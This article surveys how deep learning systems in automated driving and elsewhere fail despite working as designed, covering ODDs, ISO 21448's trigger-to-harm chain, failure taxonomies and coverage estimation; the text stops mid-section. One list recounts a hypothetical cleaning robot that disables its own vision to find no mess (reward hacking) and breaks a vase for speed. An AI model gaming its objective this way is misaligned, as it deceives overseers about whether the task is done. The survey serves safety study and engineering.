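# Safety failures of deep learning that come from open-world operation and from evaluation

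## How a neural network's weakness becomes a hazard

A deep neural network is a computer program that uses many layers of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a list of the objects in that image. The arithmetic depends on numbers called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers collect examples with correct answers, then run a procedure that automatically adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs mostly match those answers. Carmakers use this method, called deep learning, to locate pedestrians and lane markings, and hospitals use it to read scans. Developers also use it to build the language models that write text and computer code.

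A machine that relies on a neural network can do harm when a part breaks, but also when every part works as intended and the network gives a wrong answer to an input that nobody prepared it for. Engineers of automated vehicles were the first to list the sources of this second kind of failure systematically, and they supplied most of the vocabulary for describing it.

### Training on a sample

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, examine the standard theory of training from the point of view of safety. Let X be an input, Y the correct answer, and h the function that the network computes. A loss function L gives a number that measures the gap between the network's answer h(X) and Y. The quantity that engineers would like to make small is the expected loss over everything the system will meet, with each case weighted by its probability:

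$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)]$$

Statisticians call R(h) the "risk", although it measures prediction error and has no necessary connection with injury. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the probabilities. What engineers have is a sample of m labelled examples, so they minimise the average loss on the sample instead:

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

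This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The engineers then compute the same kind of average on a test set of labelled data that they kept out of training, and treat the result as an estimate of how the network will perform in use.

That estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution that produces the inputs in use (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."). If so, the average loss over a growing sample approaches the true expected loss. The second is that the distribution stays fixed, so that next year's inputs resemble last year's. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) doubt both assumptions for cars. Road scenes vary in so many ways at once that even an approximately i.i.d. sample is very difficult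 to obtain, and the distribution shifts as sensors age and the world changes.

Problems remain even when the assumptions hold. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a fair sample may contain no examples from regions where inputs are improbable. No data constrain the network's output in those regions, so it depends on the built-in biases of the chosen type of model. The theory also concerns long-run averages, whereas a real system makes a finite number of predictions, and its losses on those can be well above the expected value. They grant that little of this uncertainty remains in applications with large training and test sets and the ability to explore the range of inputs. They do not include driving among these applications, because systems that act in the physical world have too many possible outcomes for training samples to give even mild coverage.

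### The open world and the operational design domain

Much of machine learning also implicitly assumes that the categories in the data are the only ones that exist, a simplification that *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, calls the closed-set assumption. An ordinary classifier trained on cats and dogs, for example, has to label a horse as one or the other. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a matching assumption about time, that the environment is stationary and the model does not change after deployment.

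Public roads are an open world, an operating environment that changes over time and whose objects, events and conditions nobody can list in advance. The number of unknown categories has no limit, so a developer can never add them all.

Developers respond by limiting where and when the system may operate. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", as the engineering society SAE puts it. These conditions may include road types, regions, weather and times of day. For example, a developer might choose motorways in daylight without snow. *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out a hierarchical scheme for describing such domains by their static and dynamic attributes.

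An ODD limits the conditions a system will meet, but it still leaves room for unfamiliar ones. A car restricted to motorways in daylight can still encounter unfamiliar vehicles and lost cargo. Somebody must also keep the system inside its ODD. In an aircraft, the pilot is supposed to do this by staying out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a car without a driver has to do this for itself. It must not set out in the wrong conditions, and it needs an acceptably safe response when a sudden downpour takes it outside its ODD halfway through a trip.

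### From triggering condition to harm

For decades automotive safety engineering dealt mainly with malfunctions. The standard for these, ISO 26262, covers hardware that fails and software that departs from its design, on the assumption that the design itself is safe. A newer standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), does not rely on that assumption. It covers hazardous behaviour in systems that are free of the faults in ISO 26262, and its introduction names machine learning as a technology to which the problem particularly applies.

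The standard traces such behaviour through a chain of causes. ISO uses the following terms.

- A **functional insufficiency** is a weakness in a component or in the vehicle as a whole. Either the specification has a gap or the technology has a limit, such as the range of a sensor. It does nothing until some circumstance activates it.
- A **triggering condition** is that circumstance, a specific feature of the situation on the road.
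- An **output insufficiency** is what then comes out of the component: a wrong, missing or late result.
- **Hazardous behaviour** is what the vehicle does in consequence, if the faulty output gets that far.

ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign beside a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is inaccurate perception, and the trigger is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

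Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch apply the chain to a neural network using the example of an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. They call the lack of similar signs in the training data a safety concern, meaning a source of a functional insufficiency in a network. The insufficiency here is the network's inability to recognise signs of this design. It is present from the end of training but goes unnoticed as long as the car meets only ordinary signs. When the car approaches the new sign, which is the triggering condition, the network fails to recognise it. This failure is the output insufficiency, and it leads the car to enter the junction without stopping.

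Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that hazardous behaviour becomes a hazardous event only in a situation where it can hurt someone. At the junction, this might mean a car is on the crossing road, and even then its driver may brake in time to prevent harm. A vehicle with this weakness could therefore run the same sign on an empty road for weeks without an accident that reveals the weakness.

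The chain can also break earlier. If the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops and no hazard follows. The network may even classify the sign correctly, since an input that was missing from training only makes an error more likely. The danger also depends on how long an error lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that an object detector that misses an obstacle in one camera frame may do no damage, because the car can make up for the delay by braking harder a moment later, whereas a miss that persists throughout the approach ends in a collision. They propose specifying dangerous errors as patterns over time, for instance by how long in total the detector loses the obstacle. A test that scores each frame separately gives ten scattered misses the same score as ten consecutive ones.

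The cause of a failure can be harder to classify than the chain suggests. ISO gives the inability to handle uncommon road signs as an example of a gap in the specification, while Abrecht and colleagues trace nearly the same event to the training data. These two causes would be easy to distinguish in conventional software. But a neural network has no written rule for each sign, and its training data largely serve as its specification, so both descriptions fit.

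Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found a deeper flaw in the standard, which never defines "hazardous behaviour". Its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on that term, and its diagrams explain that term using the other three. The researchers instead define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as any behaviour, including an omission, that can lead to a hazard. In their example, an automated car is behind a truck carrying plates of ice, which the car's sensors can observe only poorly, and the hazardous behaviour is not adjusting the distance. This criticism does not invalidate the four-link chain, but anyone who wants to attach probabilities to the chain needs their definitions. ISO began studying a working draft of the standard's next edition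 in July 2026.

A recall by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is an example. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would, in certain circumstances, drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The defect lies in how the whole vehicle behaves under particular conditions, which is the kind of failure ISO 21448 describes, whether or not a neural network caused it. Waymo updated the software. In November 2026, the agency opened a query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software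 Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. The agency is examining whether the remedy was adequate and has reached no finding. Without the distance driven, the incident count also cannot show whether the rate rose or fell.

### Average error and risk

Safety engineers use the word "risk" differently from statisticians. For ISO it combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm, and a common shorthand, which Abrecht and colleagues adopt, is exposure times severity: how often the dangerous situation arises, multiplied by how bad the result is. (The full scheme has more factors. Putze and colleagues list controllability, the chance for people to avert the harm, and the probability of meeting the triggering condition.)

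Average loss gives more weight to frequent situations because they make up more of the sample. It usually does not account for the severity of errors, since a standard loss function weights every example equally. Abrecht and colleagues note that classifying a person as road is more dangerous than classifying a bus as a truck. To illustrate the consequence with invented numbers, suppose two models each label 10,000 objects, and overlooking a person is 1,000 times as severe as confusing a bus with a truck.

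| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Buses labelled as trucks (severity 1) | 80 | 148 |
| People labelled as road (severity 1,000) | 20 | 2 |
| All errors | 100 | 150 |
| Average error | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Risk per object | 2.008 | 0.215 |

The last row shows the sum of each error's frequency times its severity. For model A this is 0.008 × 1 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 2.008. Model A has a better average than model B but more than nine times the risk. Model B is the safer choice whenever overlooking a person counts for at least about four times as much as confusing a bus with a truck, so this result does not depend on a factor as large as 1,000.

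Engineers can reduce this problem by multiplying the loss on each example by a weight for severity, or by adding more of the dangerous cases to the training data, which has a similar effect. Both steps are part of ordinary design and training, and both help, but only with examples that somebody has collected. A type of sign with no examples in the data contributes nothing to the loss, whatever weight it is given.

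Koopman and Widen object to the multiplication itself. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would still refuse to call that result acceptable. They propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system has to satisfy, including a limit on total risk.

### Sources of failure outside the network

Abrecht and colleagues sort their safety concerns into four categories: the open world, the data, the network's characteristics, and the network's analysis and evaluation. They regard the first and last as problems for any component of an automated vehicle, even one without a neural network. This suggests that some failures come from the open world and from evaluation, and that better design and training alone do not remove them. Evidence from driving, medicine and language models can test this thesis.

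Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that stating how often a system fails within its operational design domain (ODD) requires knowing the probability of every input the domain can produce. Nobody can characterise that distribution perfectly for automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road. A better network makes fewer errors, but its developers know no more than before about how often the inputs on which it still fails will occur.

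*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) summarises the more hopeful approach of ISO 21448. Developers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, then work to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Koopman and Widen read the standard as presuming that this work can reduce risk to a reasonable level before the first release. They doubt that it can if the remaining hazards are very numerous and each is very rare, because a search before release will then miss many of them.

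## Taxonomies of failure and what they are for

Developers who search for hazards before release have to decide where to look. Since 2016, researchers have published many lists of the ways machine learning can fail, partly to help developers decide. Some lists sort failures by their source, others by whether an attacker was involved or by the kind of remedy. The choice of categories depends largely on who will use the list.

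### Fourteen safety concerns

In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch (2020) described nine safety concerns and ten ways to mitigate them. They wrote the list for engineers who have to argue that a car's perception is safe. After discussions with safety experts and engineers, Abrecht and colleagues revised the nine into fourteen concerns in four categories.

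| Category | Safety concern | The problem | Compared with 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limited specifiability of the ODD | No description of the road environment can extend to every detail | Split from a broader concern |
| | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Finite data miss parts of the domain | Split from the same concern |
| | Distribution shift over time | The world and the sensors change after training | Kept |
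| Data | Leakage | Test data share information with training data | Kept |
| | Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong labels teach errors and also distort test results | Kept |
| | Susceptibility to biases | Some groups or conditions are over- or under-represented | Split from the same concern |
| | Domain mismatch | Development data come from another camera, region or simulator | Split from the same concern |
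| Network | Idiosyncrasies of model building | Choices of data, loss function and architecture have side effects | New |
| | Uncertainty quantification | The network's confidence does not match its chance of being right | Extended |
| | Brittleness | Changes that leave the meaning of an input intact alter the output | Kept |
| | Incomprehensibility | Nobody can trace how the network reaches its output | Kept |
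| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | What developers want, what they write down and what the network does all differ | New |
| | Safety-agnostic evaluation | Average scores ignore how dangerous each error is | Extended |
| | Unknown predictions in the long tail | Tests contain too few rare cases to show how the network handles them | Kept |

The 2020 list had a single concern about data that approximate the real world poorly. Abrecht and colleagues split it into four because the causes differ. Nobody can fully specify or cover an open world, whereas bias and domain mismatch depend at least partly on how developers collect and process their data. The categories are meant to help an organisation divide the work among its system engineers, data engineers, machine-learning engineers and testers.

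One of the two new concerns is about model building, a step that Willers and colleagues had treated as a black box. For example, training a network to withstand manipulated images can lower its performance on ordinary ones. The other, less obvious concern is about intentions and requirements. Abrecht and colleagues admit that these arguably belong to systems engineering, but they included the concern because training determines much of what a network does and nobody writes that part down.

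Brittleness is the easiest concern to demonstrate. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey, and the network then detected a person. In video, a brittle detector may find an object in one frame and miss it in the next, although the scene has hardly changed. Incomprehensibility causes harm indirectly, by making failures harder to analyze. Willers and colleagues point out that fault tree analysis, a standard method for tracing a failure to its possible causes, requires causal links that engineers can hardly ever extract from a network.

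This last example does not quite fit Abrecht and colleagues' definition of a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency, because a badly chosen test score lets an existing weakness in a network go unnoticed rather than creating one. The older definition by Willers and colleagues fits the list better because it also includes properties that make safety hard to assess.

### Separating problems from remedies

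Abrecht and colleagues list only problems and leave remedies to later work. One reason is that the same error can have different causes that need different remedies, so an engineer who starts from the error could easily pick the wrong remedy. For example, a network may miss a stop sign because the sign's design is unfamiliar, or because someone has stuck on an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that misleads the network. More varied training data would help with the unfamiliar design, but the patch needs something like adversarial training, which means training the network on manipulated images.

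Another reason is that remedies and problems do not match one to one. In Willers and colleagues' mapping, reliable confidence information helps with five of the nine concerns, and five of the ten remedies apply to rare critical situations. Problems also carry over between projects more easily than remedies do, because engineers usually have to adapt and evaluate a remedy for a particular system.

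The separation leaves open how much mitigation is enough. Willers and colleagues note that many remedies produce a score, but engineers often cannot derive the threshold at which it indicates safety. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) address this problem for a driverless regional train by breaking each concern down until engineers can answer it with yes or no. "Lack of robustness" is too broad to measure, so for a train they narrow it to resistance to particular conditions such as fog or heavy rain, which would hardly matter to a vehicle inside a factory. Where no numerical measure is available, the requirement can be that a set number of independent experts approve a design decision. Somebody still has to choose the thresholds and the number of experts. The researchers also advise teams to drop concerns that do not apply and add new ones as they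 are discovered.

### Research problems and real accidents

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for machine-learning researchers and looked for problems that were ready for experiments. They sort accidents by the point at which the development process went wrong, and illustrate them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- The designer may choose the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that makes cleaning faster (a negative side effect), or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
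- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask people about every object (scalable oversight).
- The objective may be right while the learning goes wrong. The robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or uses office habits on a factory floor (distributional shift).

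Distributional shift is the closest of these five problems to the Bosch list. Amodei and colleagues define accidents as the result of poor design, such as a wrong objective or a careless learning process, so failures that occur despite careful work fit their definition only loosely. None of the five problems concerns tests that miss failures.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed four research areas: robustness to unusual events and attacks, monitoring for hazards, alignment with human values that are hard to specify, and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this conception of safety is broader than the one in the 2016 paper. Abrecht and colleagues object that it mixes problems with solutions, since a lack of robustness is a problem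 and monitoring is a remedy for several problems. The mixture does little harm to a researcher looking for a project, but it is a bigger nuisance for an engineer who has to show that every known problem has a remedy.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examines whether such categories explain what goes wrong in practice. It takes three of the five problems from 2016 and looks for real cases that match each description.

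Two fatal crashes serve as the examples of unsafe exploration. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida in May 2016. Uber's software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's did not distinguish the white side of the truck from the sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board put more emphasis on how people supervised the systems. It blamed an inadequate safety culture at Uber, where managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did. In the Tesla case, it named overreliance on automation among the key causes and found that the car's method of monitoring the driver's use of the steering wheel did not keep the driver engaged.

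Raji and Dobbe's case for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that IBM built for the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which invested $62 million in it over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it drew on guidelines and journal articles. Then a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the system's predictions. The programme ended without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on patients. For side effects, Raji and Dobbe chose a lawsuit over customers' private records in a contest to improve Netflix's recommendations. The harm came from the company's choice of data, not from anything the algorithm did.

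They conclude that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction, and more often find a breakdown between people, organisations and tools. Four cases chosen to fit three definitions cannot show how common this is. How the cases are classified is also debatable, since the pedestrian outside the crosswalk could equally be an example of distributional shift. Their criticism still applies to the Bosch list, which has no category for managers who rarely check on their test drivers.

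### Attackers, strategies and causes

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, wanted software developers, security teams, lawyers and policymakers to use the same words. They divide failures by whether an attacker caused them. Eleven are intentional, such as contaminating the training data or recovering private information from a model's answers. Six are unintentional:

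- reward hacking
- side effects
- distributional shifts
- natural adversarial examples, which are unmanipulated inputs that fool the system
- common corruptions, such as noisy or tilted images
- incomplete testing, meaning that nobody tested the system in realistic conditions

For the lawyers, they also record whether each attack breaks the traditional rules on access to a computer system. Seven of the eleven do not, because the attacker only submits queries or data, as any user might. They prescribe no technical remedies, on the grounds that defences depend on the situation.

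Much of the later work concerned security. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recounts how the company worked with the research organisation MITRE and eleven others in 2020 to codify attacks on machine learning, work that became the MITRE ATLAS knowledge base. It also introduces a list of failures for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The list, which was largely a forecast, separates safety failures from security failures, and failures unique to agents from those already seen in other AI systems. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), a year of attacking deployed agents confirmed some of the predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated, and the company added seven categories.

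Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, reviewed about 300 papers and sorted techniques, rather than failures, into three strategies from safety engineering: make the model inherently safe, improve its performance and robustness, or detect its errors while it runs. They also distinguish three types of error. Generalisation error occurs even on data like the training data, distributional error is the increase in error when the data differ from the training data, and adversarial error comes from deliberate manipulation. A team can use the taxonomy as a checklist and notice, for example, that it has worked only on accuracy and has no way to detect errors in operation. The taxonomy applies only to the learned component, not to the safety of a whole system.

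Burton traces how a single failure develops, using much the same chain as ISO 21448, and classifies safety measures by where they interrupt it. Some measures remove causes at design time, while others stop errors from spreading during operation, for instance through a plausibility check. Burton also includes "exacerbating factors", which weaken the safety measures. For example, developers cannot correct a bias against a class of object by collecting more data if they cannot obtain examples of that class.

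### Failure classes from deployment logs

Experts drew up nearly all of these categories from the literature and their own experience. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, derive failure classes from recordings instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Software selects frames from before and after the failure, and drops those that nearly repeat one another.
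2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, writes down a probable cause.
3. A language model groups all the explanations several times, following differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one set of classes.
4. The language model assigns each recording to the classes that fit, and flags those that fit none.

The researchers first tried this on kitchen robots, using recordings that experts had already sorted into eight kinds of failure. The merged classes covered all eight. The individual explanations were less dependable, agreeing with the experts' reasons in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of cases with a real robot. A language model judged both comparisons.

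When applied to 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses, the method produced classes such as rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and unsafe lane changes, which closely match an existing typology from the US Department of Transportation. However, all of these cars had human drivers, because no failure logs from automated vehicles were publicly available. The classes therefore describe how people crash, and a neural network may fail in other ways.

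To test whether the classes are useful, the researchers gave them to a vision-language model and used it to check new recordings for signs of danger. They compared it with the same model without the classes, and with a conventional classifier trained on labelled examples. The F1 scores below combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected (100 is perfect). "Unfamiliar" refers to videos from a separate crash dataset, or recordings from an indoor robot in a different building.

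| Monitor | Driving, familiar | Driving, unfamiliar | Indoor robot, familiar | Indoor robot, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 65.3 | 25.2 | 78.8 | 22.4 |
| Vision-language model without the classes | 54.1 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 40.5 |
| Vision-language model with the classes | 71.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 |

The trained classifier does well on familiar data and very badly on unfamiliar data. The monitor with the failure classes beats it there by 52.7 points in driving and 27.6 points indoors. But most of that lead comes from the general-purpose model, which is far ahead even without the classes. The classes themselves add 8.3 and 9.5 points. (The driving monitor's higher score on unfamiliar videos probably means that those videos were easier to judge.)

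A further experiment is better evidence for the classes. The researchers used the classes to decide where to collect 40,000 more training samples for the indoor robot, for instance near featureless walls and thin objects. This reduced its failure rate from 46% to 18%, while collecting the same number of samples uniformly reduced it only to 34%.

### One missed scooter rider

Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters as an unforeseen addition to traffic. Many detection datasets do not contain them, so a network will generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian. Suppose instead that the network misses the rider altogether and the car does not brake. The developers had collected their training and test data before scooters came to the city. Each scheme classifies this failure differently.

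| Scheme | Classification | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrecht and colleagues | Shift over time, insufficient coverage, unknown predictions in the long tail | Data collection, updating and testing all had a gap | Which gap mattered most |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Unintentional: distributional shift, incomplete testing | There was no attacker, so this is not a security incident | Why the data and tests lacked scooters |
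| Amodei and colleagues | Distributional shift | A better objective would not have helped | The test that missed the problem |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness, monitoring | An anomaly detector might have raised an alarm | The difference between a cause and a missing safeguard |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Distributional error | Which techniques to try, such as run-time detection | Where the error came from |
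| Burton | A chain from missing data to a missed rider to no braking | Every point at which a measure could have broken the chain | How often the car will meet scooters |
| Gupta and colleagues | At first an outlier, later perhaps a class of its own | How frequent the failure is among recorded failures | Causes that do not show on video, such as old training data |

The failure's category depends on the details. If the network had labelled the rider a pedestrian, the car would probably have braked, but it might have expected the rider to move at walking pace. Under the Bosch scheme, the lack of a scooter category would then also count as a labelling and specification problem. Raji and Dobbe would presumably ask who at the company knew that scooters had arrived in the city and why the cars kept driving, which none of the seven schemes has a heading for.

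### Overlap, counting and fit

Under the Bosch scheme, the scooter falls into three categories. Abrecht and colleagues argue that such overlap is harmless, because a remedy for the shared part addresses every concern involved. They also think some overlaps are worth keeping. For example, software that detects drift in the data may help with both shift over time and domain mismatch, but merging the two concerns would obscure the fact that developers can choose their cameras but cannot control what appears on the road.

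This answer works for a checklist, where the main danger is forgetting something, but not for counting failures. If one crash belongs to three categories, the category totals add up to more than the number of crashes, and they depend on how readily the analyst assigns a crash to a category. The fourteen concerns come from expert discussion and include no frequencies, so a manager cannot use them to decide whether to spend the next million on better labels or on rarer data. Microsoft's experience with its list for agents suggests treating expert categories as hypotheses, some of which will turn out to be wrong.

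Counting incidents has its own problems. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that no single correct taxonomy exists and that their models can produce plausible but false explanations. Logs contain only failures that somebody recognised and recorded. Before a first release, a developer needs to think about failures that have not happened yet, which an expert list can include.

The Bosch list is also limited to perception networks that learn mainly from labelled data and whose outputs do not influence their later inputs. Abrecht and colleagues say that end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands, brings further challenges. Feedback is unavoidable there because steering changes what the camera records next. A small error can take the car somewhere that the drivers in its training data never went. Amodei and colleagues had in mind learning agents that act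 on their surroundings, so the problems they describe are more useful here.

The list partly applies to language models. A closely similar form of leakage occurs when test questions appear in the training text, and brittleness and misaligned specifications also apply. Labelling quality applies less directly, because a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, so the text itself provides the labels.

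Other failures have no obvious place among the fourteen. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) proposes six classes for applications that use language models: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. Model drift includes a case that the Bosch list does not consider, in which a supplier changes the model without telling the companies that use it. Bajaj's example is from March 2023, when developers reported that GPT-4 was following instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Integration failures occur in the connections between the model and other software, for instance when an application retrieves an outdated document and the model repeats it.

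Bajaj also reports that 53% of 36 public incidents were "silent", meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, often weeks later. This figure is weak evidence because it omits incidents that nobody has discovered, and because the public sources include the inquiry into Horizon, a British Post Office accounting system that dates from 1999 and contains no language model. The other 14 incidents in the full set of 50 are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised patterns.

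## Why the operating world cannot be fully specified or sampled

Abrecht and colleagues begin their list of safety concerns with two limits that come from the road environment rather than the network. Engineers cannot describe an operational design domain (ODD) in every relevant detail, and they cannot record everything that happens in it. Either limit can leave a car facing something its developers did not prepare for, so the two are easy to confuse. Engineers improve a description by analysing the road more closely and improve coverage by driving and recording more, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

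### The limits of description

Abrecht and colleagues use a single road junction to show the limits of describing the operating world. For the software that plans the car's path, the description must cover the lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users, and how they are arranged. A neural network that processes camera images needs a longer description, because its output may also depend on the light, the weather, and the colour and texture of every object. Engineers can keep adding properties, but at the level of pixels the possibilities are practically infinite. For a one-megapixel colour image with 256 brightness levels in each of three channels, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits.

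Almost all of those images are meaningless noise, so this count exaggerates the problem. But even a coarse description of scenes allows too many combinations to record. Suppose engineers describe each scene by only 20 attributes, such as weather, road surface and the type of vehicle ahead, with five possible values for each. That gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. A fleet that recorded a million new combinations every day would need about 260,000 years to record them all. Testers can instead cover all 4,750 possible pairs of values with a few dozen well-chosen scenes, but they may then miss a failure that requires three particular conditions at once.

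It is also hard to know which attributes to list. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every property of the world that is relevant to a system. Relevance depends on the software as well as on the road. For example, the texture of a coat doesn't matter to a human driver but may change what a network detects.

They advise using the ODD as a plan for collecting data. Engineers use it to decide in which places, weather and traffic to record, and the recordings then capture real-world details that nobody thought to specify. Varied public roads are better for this than a test track or a simulator, where people have placed nearly everything in the scene.

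### The limits of coverage

Any collection of recorded road scenes is finite, and some objects appear in almost every scene while others hardly ever appear. A detector may be less accurate on the rare objects because it had few examples to learn from. Rare events can matter as much as common ones. If risk is exposure times severity, an event that is 1,000 times rarer than another but 1,000 times as severe contributes equally to risk.

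Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two ways in which data can misrepresent the domain. The proportions may be wrong, for instance because the developers recorded mostly in summer. Engineers who know the true proportions can correct this by reweighting the examples. Or the data may lack part of the domain, which reweighting cannot fix.

Engineers can use a list of operating conditions to find gaps in their recordings, such as snow at night, and use the recordings to find objects missing from the list. But they can check coverage only for attributes that somebody has named, so they may have data for every condition on the list and still have none for the situation that causes the next accident.

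### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, which covers hazardous behaviour in systems without faults, accounts for this incomplete knowledge by dividing driving scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The developers have identified the scenario and the car handles it, such as an ordinary stop sign in daylight | The developers have identified a scenario that the car handles dangerously, such as a roadside sign that its sensors mistake for a vehicle |
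| **Unknown** | Nobody has considered the scenario, but the car would cope, for instance by stopping at an unfamiliar sign | Nobody has considered the scenario, and the car would behave dangerously |

When engineers know of a hazardous scenario, they can redesign the function or remove the scenario from the ODD, then test whether the change worked. They first have to find unknown hazardous scenarios, by analysis or by driving, and each discovery moves a scenario from the bottom row to the top. They can't directly inspect the scenarios that remain in the bottom row. Abrecht and colleagues note that the standard therefore requires developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in the field in case their risk estimate was wrong or the world has changed.

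Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system as well as the situation. A junction that is harmless for one software version can be hazardous for the next, so an update can invalidate some of the existing hazard classifications even if nothing on the road has changed.

### Estimating what the data missed

Developers cannot list the scenarios they have missed, but they can estimate how often their cars will meet one. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Engineers sort N observed scenes into types and count the types that occur exactly once. If that count is n₁, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next scene will be of an unseen type is

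$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1}{N}$$

This works because we can treat a scene removed at random from the data as the next scene on the road. Its type is missing from the remaining data only if that type occurred exactly once, and the probability of picking such a scene is n₁/N.

The algebra gives the same answer. If type i has probability pᵢ, then N independent scenes all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The total probability of everything missed is therefore, on average,

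$$M_N = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^N$$

The expected number of types seen exactly once in N scenes is the sum of N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹ over all types, where pᵢ is the probability of type i. Dividing by N gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the expected total probability of the types still unseen after N − 1 scenes. With a million scenes, the difference between N and N − 1 hardly matters. We can therefore estimate the probability of unseen types by dividing the number of types seen once by N, without knowing how many types exist or how common each one is.

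For example, if a million recorded scenes contain 2,000 types that each occur once, an estimated 0.2% of new scenes (2,000/1,000,000) will be of types absent from the data. A fleet that encounters a million scenes a day would then meet about 2,000 such scenes daily.

Most of these encounters may be harmless, because a network can respond correctly to something new. The estimate covers the whole bottom row of the ISO table, which includes both hazardous and non-hazardous scenarios. If the car mishandles one unseen scene in a thousand, the fleet has two failures a day from unseen scenes. Engineers have to estimate the fraction it mishandles separately, and existing recordings are little help because they contain no unseen types.

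The method also assumes that scenes are independent draws from a distribution that does not change. Consecutive video frames are far from independent. An unusual truck that stays in view for ten seconds appears in hundreds of frames, so the method no longer counts its type as seen only once, even though the fleet has met only one such truck. Developers should therefore count separate encounters rather than frames.

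Finally, the result depends on how finely types are defined. If "junction" is one type, it will soon occur many times, and the estimate may fall to zero. If a type includes the position of every leaf, each scene is unique and the estimate is 100%. Statistics alone cannot determine the right level of detail, so any estimate of coverage is limited by how the types are described.

### Why more data pay off slowly

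Whether ten times as much data reduces the missing probability to a tenth depends on the tail of the distribution, which consists of the many types that are each rare.

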